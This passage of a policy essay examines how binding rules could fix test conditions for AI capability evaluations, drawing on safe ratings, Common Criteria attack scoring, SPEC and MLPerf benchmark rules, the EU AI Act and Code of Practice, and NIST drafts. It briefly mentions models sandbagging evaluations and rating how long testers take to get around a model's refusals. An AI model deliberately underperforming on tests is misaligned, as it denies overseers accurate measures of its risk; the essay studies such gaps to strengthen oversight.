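| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke types |

The total gives the *attack potential* an attacker needs: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) or beyond High (25 and over). A product certified at VAN.3 has to resist attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic potential, so it fails if an attack scoring 13 or less succeeds. The limit is 19 for VAN.4 and 24 for VAN.5.

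Suppose an attack takes two months and requires an expert, public information, moderate access and specialised equipment. The attack's score is 7 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 21, so the product fails VAN.5 but can still meet VAN.4.

The manual's example is a terminal that users unlock with a number of four to six digits. The digits must all be different and can't form a run such as 7654. In the worst case, a user picks only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

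That earns one point for time. A layman can do it with standard equipment and no knowledge of the system, so these factors add nothing. The manual gives a total of 1, but it also describes the access as easy, which is worth another point in its table. It defines easy access as less than a day, so 42 hours at the terminal should arguably count as moderate access, for a total of 5. The discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict, because a product with any total below 10 fails every level. For an attack close to a boundary, a four-point difference could decide whether the product passes.

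The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for different technologies. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), written for the EU's certification scheme, interprets the method for one group of products, drawing on past evaluations and industry advice. Simply adding the scores also causes problems, because weaknesses that each score well can be easier to exploit together, and attackers can trade one factor for another, for example by buying equipment to save time. The manual tells evaluators to use the less expensive combination.

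Scoring an attack afterwards, instead of limiting the testers' effort in advance, lets highly skilled evaluators use everything they know and then work out what a weaker attacker would have needed to do the same. AI testers could likewise elicit a dangerous ability with the best methods available, then ask which misuse actors could repeat it. The method helps less when the evaluators find no successful attack, because there is nothing to score and the result depends on how well they searched.

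### A sketch for an AI misuse actor

The next table is a sketch of how this scoring could apply to AI. It is not an existing method, and the points are taken from the Common Criteria without any data on AI misuse to support them. In this invented case, testers get a model to complete a simulated attack on a computer network. At first, the model is available only through its developer's servers. Later, the developer publishes the weights, and someone shares a working scaffold.

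| Factor | Possible meaning for AI | Hosted model | Published weights and shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time spent on elicitation and on the attack | Two weeks: 2 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Skill with AI agents and in the subject | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Non-public information about the model | None needed: 0 | None needed: 0 |
| Opportunity | Attempts possible before the provider blocks the account | Moderate: 4 | Unlimited: 0 |
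| Equipment | Computing power and special software | Ordinary computer: 0 | Rented servers: 4 |
| Total | | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 7 (Basic) |

The model is equally capable in both columns, but in the second, weaker actors can use the ability. A score like this would therefore need a date and a statement of how people could access the model.

An AI agent may also succeed on only some of its attempts. Evaluators could handle this as the manual handles guessing, by converting the average number of attempts needed into time. If an agent succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, an attacker needs 20 on average, and evaluators could count the time and computing power for all 20. But the terminal confirms a correct guess at once, whereas an attacker who can't tell when an AI agent has succeeded would need more expertise than the number of attempts suggests.

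The knowledge factor fits AI models worst. Secret design documents help an attacker find flaws in a smart card, but with an AI model, permission to train it helps most. A serious version for AI would probably need a separate access factor, with points based on experiments like those on password-locked models.

### Base and peak results

Computer benchmarks have the opposite problem, because manufacturers try very hard to get a good score. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit whose members include hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. In May 2026, it released SPEC CPU 2026, the latest version of its test of computing speed (SPEC, 2026). The test's four suites contain 52 benchmarks, including a chess engine and a model of ocean currents.

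Testers receive these programs as source code and use a *compiler* to turn them into software the machine can run. The compiler's settings affect the speed, and SPEC acknowledges that any single choice of settings might seem arbitrary to people with other needs, so it allows two kinds of result. Testers use the same set of optimisations for every program in a suite to get a *base* result, but may tune the settings for each program separately to get a *peak* result. Base is meant to reflect what users get if they care about speed but don't want to tune each program, while peak is for those willing to do more work. Every legal base result also satisfies the peak rules, but a peak result doesn't necessarily satisfy the base rules.

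The SPEC rules require testers to disclose the base score but leave the peak score optional. One result published by SPEC (2025) under the earlier CPU 2017 rules lists its peak score as "Not Run". Making the peak score optional is reasonable when a buyer wants to compare machines. But the tuned result matters most for a claim that an AI model stays below a danger threshold, so a two-track rule for AI would have to require developers to report it.

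Testers either run each program three times and report the median time, or run it twice and report the slower time, so they can't pick their best run. They must also describe every condition that affects performance and use only components that customers can obtain.

### The compiler that knew the benchmark

These precautions did not prevent a large problem with the previous version, SPEC CPU 2017. In 2024, SPEC added a disclaimer to more than 2,600 published results, as Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports. Testers had used an Intel compiler that specifically sped up both versions of one program, xalancbmk. SPEC ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data for a change with "narrow applicability", according to the note quoted in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. TechSpot's *Intel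 appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the finding to an internal SPEC audit.

Requiring the same settings for every program doesn't stop this, because a compiler can still treat one program specially under shared settings. A gain on one program also raises the overall score, which is a geometric mean. In the current suite of 14 integer benchmarks for throughput, doubling the speed of one program would raise the score by 5.1% (a factor of 2^(1/14)).

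SPEC's 2026 rules ban such *benchmark specials* and set out how to identify them. A method is a benchmark special if, for example, it recognises the benchmark by its name or file path. A method is acceptable if it speeds up at least part of one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method on and the median of ten with it off. If neither condition holds, or both do, the rules use less objective criteria, such as whether the method would reasonably help any real program.

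Testers could apply the same idea to AI scaffolds by running unrelated tasks with and without a feature. OpenAI's context-management features for ARC-AGI-3 would be good candidates to pass, since the company uses them in its products. The hand-made scaffold that worked only on a familiar game would probably fail.

The threshold would have to be much higher than 1.75%, though, because AI scores are noisier than computer timings. The earlier example had 100 items with ten attempts each and an average score of 60%. The 95% interval for those items is about 1.8 points either way, so the interval for a difference between two settings is about 2.5 points either way. A relative gain of 1.75% is about one point, and detecting it would take more than five times as many attempts.

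### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train or run AI models. It compares machines on a given model, whereas a capability evaluation usually compares models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that in the *closed* division, every company must use the same model as the reference version, so that differences come from the hardware and the software that runs the model. In the *open* division, companies may retrain the model or use another. Each benchmark also has a quality target, which keeps a company from gaining speed by accepting much worse answers.

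AIwire (2025) reports that 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results to version 5.0 of the inference benchmark, with most activity in the closed division for data centres. The median score on one model, Llama 2 70B, was twice as high as a year earlier, and the best score was 3.3 times as high. Because the model was the same, the gains reflect progress in the systems that run it.

MLCommons also regulates claims about MLPerf results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require comparisons to identify any difference in version or division, and forbid mixing MLPerf results with results from outside the scheme. The reports that compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 using scores from different harnesses would have broken a similar rule for AI scores.

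### Limits of the comparison with AI

People who test safes want to open them. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes the company's testing as independent and third-party. The company faces some commercial pressure because the manufacturers are its customers, but a hole in a steel door is hard to dispute. By contrast, AI developers often test their own models for dangerous abilities, and a low score may let them release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. A developer could spend the full token budget on a poor scaffold and truthfully report that the model failed.

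SPEC shows that self-testing can work under some conditions. It has no independent auditors and openly assumes that testers are honest. But companies that want a high score have a reason to tune their machines well, and a competitor can buy the same components and try to reproduce the result. Reproduction is a much weaker check on a low danger score, because repeating a half-hearted test gives the same low score. Exposing the lack of effort takes a tester who tries harder and has enough access to the model to do so.

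Attack tools can also improve after testers issue a rating. Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) lists a February 2020 revision of UL 687 that only updated the title page. If burglars now have better saws than the testers used, a TL-30 safe may hold out for less than 30 minutes. The Common Criteria manual describes this problem for software, where people with little expertise can use an attack tool once someone distributes it freely.

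This happens faster with AI, because a new scaffold can raise an existing model's score within months. SPEC retires ageing tests. Six months after announcing CPU 2026, it stops accepting CPU 2017 results for its website, and anyone who publishes new CPU 2017 results elsewhere has to disclose that the benchmark has been retired. A regulator could let an AI safety rating expire in the same way and require a new test. If the new result were worse, the developer could restrict access to a hosted model, but nobody could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

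The hardest difference to overcome is that a general AI model has no clear boundary on what needs testing. A safe has one purpose, and its testers know where the door is and what counts as an opening. In a Common Criteria evaluation, a document called the *security target* sets out what the product has to protect and from which threats. A general AI model may be unable to break into a network and still give useful help with a biological weapon, and each of those dangers involves many tasks. A claim such as "no success on these 71 cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt" is about as precise as a safe rating, but it covers only those tasks.

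The skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps a customer fix one, so an AI developer may leave the ability in its model and add safeguards. Effort-based ratings suit the safeguards better than the ability, because a safeguard, like a safe's steel door, is meant to stop someone. Testers can state how long a team with given skills and tools took to get around a refusal, and a buyer or regulator can read that time much like a safe's TL rating.

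## What current laws and guidance require

Laws and official guidance on AI evaluations mostly call for testers to be thorough and explain their choices, but rarely specify values for test conditions. The European Union has gone furthest. It legally requires evaluations of the most advanced models and has a detailed code on how to conduct them that companies can choose to sign.

### The duty in the EU's AI Act

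Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

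The Article does not set out a protocol, and its wording can be read in two ways. "Standardised" suggests that every provider should test in the same way, while "state of the art" suggests that the method should change whenever researchers find a better one. A protocol could satisfy both by standardising a procedure, such as raising the token budget until scores level off, without prescribing the final budget.

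Providers have had this duty since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to model weights and source code, and run its own evaluations. It could therefore repeat a provider's test with a larger token budget or a better scaffold and see whether the score rises.

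### A voluntary code with the details

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is much more specific. The independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act.

Article 55 applies to a provider even if it doesn't sign the Code. The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European *harmonised standard* covers the same duties. A European standards body writes this kind of technical standard at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither the Code nor such a standard has to show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

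Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations in that assessment to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix lists what testers might adjust, including the compute a model uses during a task, the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and further training, but gives no values for these settings.

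The appendix sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, and they must match the way people are expected to use the model. The second requires a scaffold and tools equivalent to those the provider plans or is considering, and to those it knows are already used with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use. OpenAI uses its context-management features in its own products, so testing GPT-6 Astra only in ARC Prize's Standard harness would probably fall below the second minimum.

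The Code doesn't prescribe a temperature or a number of trials. Its examples of how a provider can show internal validity include large enough samples, statistical significance tests, and repeated runs under different conditions, such as stronger or weaker prompts.

Signatories must also allow for the possibility that their elicitation fell short. They divide each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and must include a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, this margin should cover uncertainties such as under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Suppose a tier starts at a score of 50%, and a provider's earlier assessments turned out to be 10 points too low. A new score of 43% would then be too close to the tier to be considered safely below it.

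Signatories also run lighter evaluations at chosen points, for example after a certain amount of training, and these don't have to meet the requirements in Appendix 3.

### Why the standard moves

The Code defines *best practice* as the methods that providers accept as best at a given time, and *state of the art* as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The standard for elicitation is the state of the art, so published research can raise it even before any provider changes its methods. If the standard were best practice, providers could keep it low by all making little effort. The UK AI Security Institute found that some cyber tasks had no successful attempt until the budget reached 50 million tokens, which is the kind of result that could raise the standard.

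The standard can also rise after a model's release. Signatories must update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to think the report no longer justifies keeping the model on the market. The Code's examples of such grounds include access to new tools, greater use of compute on a task, and materially better evaluation methods. For their most capable models, signatories must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

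A fixed token budget would be harder to keep current. The drafters recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. If progress on the UK Institute's cyber tasks continued at its recent pace, the length of task that the best models can complete would double at least eight times in two years.

The disadvantage is that a provider can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. Experts can disagree about which methods are at the forefront, especially when a technique works on some models but not others. The Code also lets a signatory use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is sensible for a small model that fails even the easiest tasks, but it also lets other providers argue that their less advanced methods are enough. To support such arguments, signatories have to record why they chose their methods.

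### Time, access and compute

Appendix 3 of the Code requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example appropriate for most risks and methods. This is close to the month METR allowed for its own protocol in 2024.

The same standard covers the outside evaluators whom signatories normally have to involve. By comparison, METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, and SecureBio had access to GPT-6 Astra for four. Neither case proves a breach, because the 20 days are an example and include preparation and analysis that testers can do without the model. The developers may also have relied on other evaluators to meet the Code. But four days would leave little time to investigate failed runs and try again.

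Teams also need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, as well as engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower a score. Where appropriate, teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The compute requirement is again relative, since "adequate" could mean 10 million tokens on one task and 100 million on another.

### The exemption for models that score no higher

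Some of these duties do not apply if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models.

To qualify under Appendix 2.2, a new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of the benchmarks used, beyond a negligible margin of error. These are quick benchmarks of both general abilities and abilities relevant to the particular risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can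 also skip the six-monthly updates.

This exemption relies on a claim that one model is no better than another, so it needs comparable test conditions. Appendix 2.2 requires the benchmarks to follow the Code's general rules for evaluations, which call for state-of-the-art methods. Those methods may have changed since the provider tested the reference model, and the appendix doesn't require the two models to have the same token budget or scaffold.

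Suppose the reference model scored 60% with 50 million tokens per task. The new model scores 55% with 10 million tokens but would score 68% with 50 million. At the lower budget it seems to qualify, although it is clearly more capable. The choice of scaffold could have an even larger effect. If a reference model had scored 70% on ARC-AGI-3 in its developer's own scaffold, GPT-6 Astra would score below the reference model in the Standard harness (62.7%) and far above it with OpenAI's features (99.9%).

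Identical settings wouldn't fully solve this, because the same prompt or scaffold can put one model at a disadvantage. The safest approach is to retest both models with the strongest current methods, put equal effort into each, and compare their best results. Retesting only the new model with better methods is also cautious, since that would make it harder for the new model to qualify.

Chance makes the comparison difficult too. If a new model and an equally capable existing one take five benchmarks with independent random errors, the new model has only a 1 in 32 chance of scoring lower on all five. The comparison therefore needs some allowance for error, but a small test can hide a large difference. If both models score 80% on a single run of 198 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about 8 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 12,300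 questions, too many for a quick benchmark.

The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, but it doesn't specify the size. Adding more questions would reduce random error but wouldn't correct for a token budget that was too small.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The main US document on test conditions is NIST AI 800-2, a draft issued in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and asked readers which were established and which were still emerging. Comments closed on 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the initial public draft.

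The Network refers testers to the draft for more detail on sampling settings and elicitation. The draft is voluntary, but it could become binding without a new law. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer, for example, could require customers to follow the draft as a term of their contracts.

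NIST's testing centre has changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as developing guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards, and testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. Mills reports that developers can submit a model for a 30-day review of national-security risks before release. The executive order behind this review rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

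NIST is preparing more guidance. NIST (2026) took comments until 6 October on a broader testing framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). In late November it opened a consultation, running until 22 February, on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task, compared with what they could do using something like an internet search.

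NIST has also worked on a formal standard for AI testing. In its outline, NIST asked how the standard should fit with existing guidance from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. It put specific test methods in an appendix because they were diverse and, in some cases, not yet mature. A regulator who wants to put exact settings into law faces the same difficulty, and a law is usually harder to correct than a standard.

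State law can bind developers where federal guidance doesn't. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. As enacted, it doesn't prescribe a prompt, a token budget or a level of elicitation. It also doesn't require developers to set a minimum token budget in their frameworks, but a developer that did so would have to keep to it.

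### The International Network's guidance and its gaps

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is also voluntary, and gives more practical advice on sampling than the EU Code does. It recommends that testers justify their sampling settings, report the reasoning effort, run several trials per item, and work out how many items they need for a reliable result. They should also record every change they make during elicitation and its effect.

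Elicitation under the EU Code is meant to measure the full range of what a model can likely do, while the Network wants testers to bring out a model's abilities to a level that suits the purpose of the test, which may be well below the model's maximum. A tester could therefore follow the Network's advice closely when assessing a customer-service product and still do too little elicitation to support a claim about a danger threshold.

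The guidance covers existing automated tests. It does not cover agent evaluations, tests of safeguards, uplift studies, assessments that need expert judges, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. For scaffolds and other issues specific to agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's protocol. It mentions token budgets only briefly, with a link to the UK Institute's work on cyber tasks. The guidance is therefore least detailed on the conditions that have changed agents' scores the most.

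The Network also says researchers haven't settled whether a version of an evaluation that uses less compute counts as good practice, or which steps a tester with little money should prioritise. This would matter a great deal for a binding rule, because requiring large budgets might leave smaller organisations unable to check developers' results, while allowing smaller budgets could let developers run weak tests. The EU Code partly addresses the problem by letting small providers ask the EU's AI Office for support or resources.

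A proposed Australian law would require leading AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, but Mills reports that it had not passed by 11 November 2026. He adds that neither Australia nor the EU has specified which methods would be enough. The EU has not set exact methods or values, but the Code's two matching requirements do rule out some weak tests.

### One cyber test under each set of rules

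| Instrument | Does it bind? | Sampling | Prompts and scaffold | Budget | Elicitation effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for providers of the most advanced models | No values | No values | No values | Protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with Article 55 | No values; large samples and repeated runs are examples of good evidence | Match misuse actors and expected use | Adequate for long runs and reruns; no number | At least state of the art; 20 business days as an example of enough time |
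| NIST AI 800-2 draft | No | Guidance on settings; nothing binding | Guidance on scaffold design; nothing binding | Nothing binding | Covered as "performance optimisation" |
| International Network's guidance | No | Justify the settings; run several trials | Tune on separate items; agent scaffolds out of scope | Report reasoning effort; no token budget | Enough for the purpose of the test |
| California's SB 53, as enacted | Yes, for the largest developers | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed; developers must follow their own framework |
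| Australia's proposed law | Not passed by 11 November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Suppose a developer tests a new model on capture-the-flag tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and reports that the model stays below a danger threshold. The UK Institute found that models were still improving on such tasks at 50 million tokens, where an average attempt cost about $10.

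A developer that had signed the EU Code would have trouble defending this test, because most misuse actors could afford the larger budget and the research is public. The developer could argue that the smaller test conclusively ruled out the risk, but that would be hard to show if many attempts ran out of tokens. A developer that hadn't signed would still have to satisfy Article 55, and the dispute would be about whether its own method was adequate.

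In the United States, the same developer could decline to follow NIST's draft, but in California it would have to check the test against its own published framework. The test would violate the framework if the developer had committed to 50 million tokens, but not if it had committed to only 2.5 million.

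## Writing a binding rule

Under California's SB 53, a developer can comply by meeting a token budget it chose itself, however low. A binding rule could set the budget for all developers, but some forms of the rule would still let a developer pass with a weak test, and others would soon be out of date.

### What each form of rule secures

The table compares the four forms of rule by what each achieves, how a tester could comply with it and still run a poor test, and which claim it suits best.

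| Form | What it secures | How to comply and still test badly | Claim it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed condition: the same value in every test | Scores that different laboratories produce under one known setting | Tune the model to the fixed setting, or rely on one that handicaps a rival | Model A is better than model B |
| Floor: at least a stated value | A known minimum of effort | Stop at the minimum, or spend it on a poor scaffold | The model stays below a danger threshold, but only as a starting point |
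| Adequacy criterion: proof that the conditions were sufficient | Evidence that more of the same effort would add little | Use a scaffold that makes the score level off early | The model stays below a danger threshold |
| Disclosure rule: state and justify the conditions | Readers who can see what the tester did | Describe a weak test accurately | The model will perform at a given level in ordinary use |

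Fixed conditions are the easiest to enforce, because using any other value breaks the rule. But they are a poor basis for a claim about a danger threshold, since someone misusing the model can ignore them. A floor lets testers do more, which helps with danger thresholds but makes scores harder to compare. For example, one developer could use 2 million tokens and another 50 million, and both would comply with a floor of 2 million.

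An adequacy criterion adjusts the token budget to the model, raising it as long as more tokens keep improving the model's performance. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how much the test will cost.

Disclosure suits ordinary use because a buyer who knows its own working conditions can compare them with the tester's. Any other claim also needs at least disclosure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability, made without describing the elicitation, is only a claim about a testing configuration. But a developer can disclose its methods without showing that they were enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework that lists prompt engineering, further training and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but doesn't explain why these methods would match the efforts of people who might misuse the model. The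 reviewers gave the framework half marks on this point.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a regulator treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 50% of its attempts at a set of cyber tasks. Suppose also that one model succeeds in 38% of attempts with 2 million tokens, 47% with 10 million and 52% with 50 million.

If the rule requires at least 2 million tokens, the developer can stop there and report a score of 38%, which is 12 points below the 50% threshold. It could also use 50 million tokens and report 52%. Both tests comply, so the developer effectively chooses whether the model crosses the threshold.

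Under the next rule, the tester keeps doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than 2 points. Applying this rule requires scores at budgets between the three already measured, so the values below come from a smooth curve through the known scores.

| Token budget | Score | Gain from the last doubling, points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 38.0% | – |
| 4 million | 42.4% | 4.4 |
| 8 million | 46.0% | 3.6 |
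| 16 million | 48.9% | 2.9 |
| 32 million | 51.0% | 2.1 |
| 64 million | 52.4% | 1.4 |

The tester stops at 64 million tokens and reports that the model is above the threshold.

Under a disclosure rule, the developer can again stop at 2 million tokens if it reports and explains the budget. An expert reader may suspect the budget was too small, especially if the developer must also report how many attempts ran out of tokens. But the developer has complied with the rule, and someone else must decide whether to accept the result.

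| Rule | Smallest budget that complies | Reported score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 2 million tokens | 2 million | 38% | Below the threshold |
| Double until the gain is under 2 points | 64 million | 52.4% | Above the threshold |
| Disclosure | Any; here 2 million | 38%, with the budget stated | Below, unless a reader rejects the test |

Error bars wouldn't fix the floor, because they account for chance and the main problem here is the budget. If the tester ran 100 tasks five times each and the 500 attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 38% would reach only about 42%.

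The doubling rule can also stop a test too early by chance. A gain of 2 points is only 10 extra successes in 500 attempts. The true gain between 8 and 16 million tokens is 2.9 points, but the tester has about a 9% chance of seeing fewer than 10 extra successes and stopping at 16 million, with a score near 49%. If the rule required two small gains in a row before stopping, the tester would have to continue to at least 32 million, where the expected score is 51%.

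The model could also improve further after the tester stops. If the last doubling added g points and each further doubling adds a fraction q of the one before, the gain still to come is

gq / (1 − q).

If g is just under 2 points and q is 0.7, the remaining gain is almost 4.7 points. A model that scored 47% when the tester stopped might still reach 50%, so the rule also needs a safety margin.

The doubling rule also tests only the token budget. Suppose the developer uses a scaffold that loses track of the task after 5 million tokens, and the scores are 38%, 42%, 43% and 43% as the budget doubles from 2 to 16 million. The scores have levelled off, so even a rule requiring two small gains lets the tester stop there and report that the model is below the threshold. A sound rule must therefore also cover the scaffold's quality.

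### Making developers justify their assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter kind of disclosure, in which developers would have to identify the main assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them as part of their case that a model is safe. These include assuming that the developer has considered all the serious threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that elicitation was adequate. Regulators would halt development if an evaluation showed unacceptable danger or the developer couldn't adequately justify its assumptions.

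In the invented case, a developer that stopped at 2 million tokens would have to defend the assumption that a larger budget wouldn't take the model past 50%, and it would have little evidence because it never tried one. Under ordinary disclosure, a developer can benefit from not knowing what its model could do with more tokens. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal removes this benefit by giving an unjustified assumption the same consequence as a failed test. It also contains no number that could go out of date.

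As they acknowledge, developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. Strict enforcement could therefore halt much of today's most advanced AI development. People who think the risks are severe may accept that, but a legislature that wants development to continue would have to settle for weaker justifications. Regulators would then need to decide which justifications are too weak, and two regulators could judge the same argument differently.

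A numerical stopping rule would make it much easier to judge whether the token budget was large enough. The regulator would still have to assess the developer's arguments about threats, tasks and the quality of its scaffold.

### The case for binding conditions

The strongest reason to bind developers is that they may gain from a weak test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that create and sell AI also play a large part in designing its evaluations, and that people use these evaluations as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A company may therefore want a high score to advertise and a low one to show its regulator.

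Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that when companies' interests diverge significantly from the public's, it is often better for regulators to prescribe or prohibit particular behaviour, or to supervise closely how companies apply broad principles. Schuett and colleagues assume that advanced AI developers' interests do diverge in this way, but favour supervision for now. Supervisors would still need some standard for testing effort. Without one, they could see that a developer had used 2 million tokens but would struggle to show that this was too few.

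A danger threshold also means little if the tester can choose how much effort to put into elicitation. In the invented case, the choice of budget moves the score by 14 points, which is more than the 12 points between the lowest score and the threshold. A law that set the threshold at 50% without specifying the elicitation would let the developer decide how strict the law was.

The remaining argument is that results must be comparable. Benjamin Arnav's *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how developers have varied the way they run SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged results over 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks.

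Even the choice of tasks can affect a score. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks from a set of 500 has solved about 334. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. Arnav wants independent organisations to run all the evaluations that developers publish with a new model, using a standard method.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations ask NIST for a tiered system, with higher standards for AI used in areas where mistakes would do the most harm, such as housing, lending and healthcare. They also warn that a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most if its designers chose the wrong thing to measure, a problem that better test conditions wouldn't fix.

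### The case against, and some replies

Many objections to a binding rule are based on the unsettled state of the science. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that evaluators haven't yet agreed on a clear definition of a good evaluation. According to AISI, the members of the International Network agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but best practice for doing so isn't settled. Schuett and colleagues conclude that evaluation requirements in legislation, regulation and technical standards should all stay abstract for now, because specific ones could quickly become obsolete.

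Standards bodies also work slowly. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and reports that standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, take 18 to 36 months to develop. A token budget chosen at the start could be badly out of date by the time the standard appeared. The paper's case study was about fairness in language models, but ISO's timetable would be a problem for capability tests too.

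This is a good argument against putting numbers in a statute or an ISO standard, but a weaker one against binding numbers at all. Roberts and Ziosi themselves want formal standards bodies to handle well-established matters and leave detailed specifications to faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests that companies first agree in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that standards organisations then build on that agreement. But an industry body has the same conflict of interest as its members, so a regulator would need the power to reject the numbers it proposes.

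Schuett and colleagues also argue that developers know best how to elicit abilities from their own models, because they have the strongest technical staff and inside knowledge, and because the best techniques can differ significantly between models. The scaffold experiments support the point about techniques, which is a strong reason not to prescribe one prompt or scaffold for tests of dangerous abilities. It is a weaker objection to a stopping rule, which leaves developers free to use whichever prompts and scaffolds work best. Schuett and colleagues were also writing in 2024, before most of the measurements of large token budgets, and they expected regulation to become more specific over time.

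A floor can also become the usual level of effort. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to pursue it instead of its purpose. A larger budget costs more and may raise the score, so a developer that wants a low score has two reasons to stop at the minimum. A rule-maker can prevent this by requiring developers to start at the floor and double the budget repeatedly.

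Brundage and colleagues still argue against loose standards, because companies would then shop around for an auditor who shared their view. They recommend durable goals, with practices that change as the technology does.

Binding conditions could also make evaluations too expensive for small evaluators. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the UK Institute's average cost was about $10 an attempt. At that rate, the 500 attempts in the invented case would cost about $5,000, before any tuning. Small organisations also struggle to influence the rules. One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi contrasted company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to manage five.

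A rule can avoid much of the testing cost by covering only developers' claims. A university with little money couldn't show that a model stays below the threshold, but enough genuine successes on a small budget could show that the model reaches it. Small evaluators should therefore remain free to publish low-budget results as long as they state the budget.

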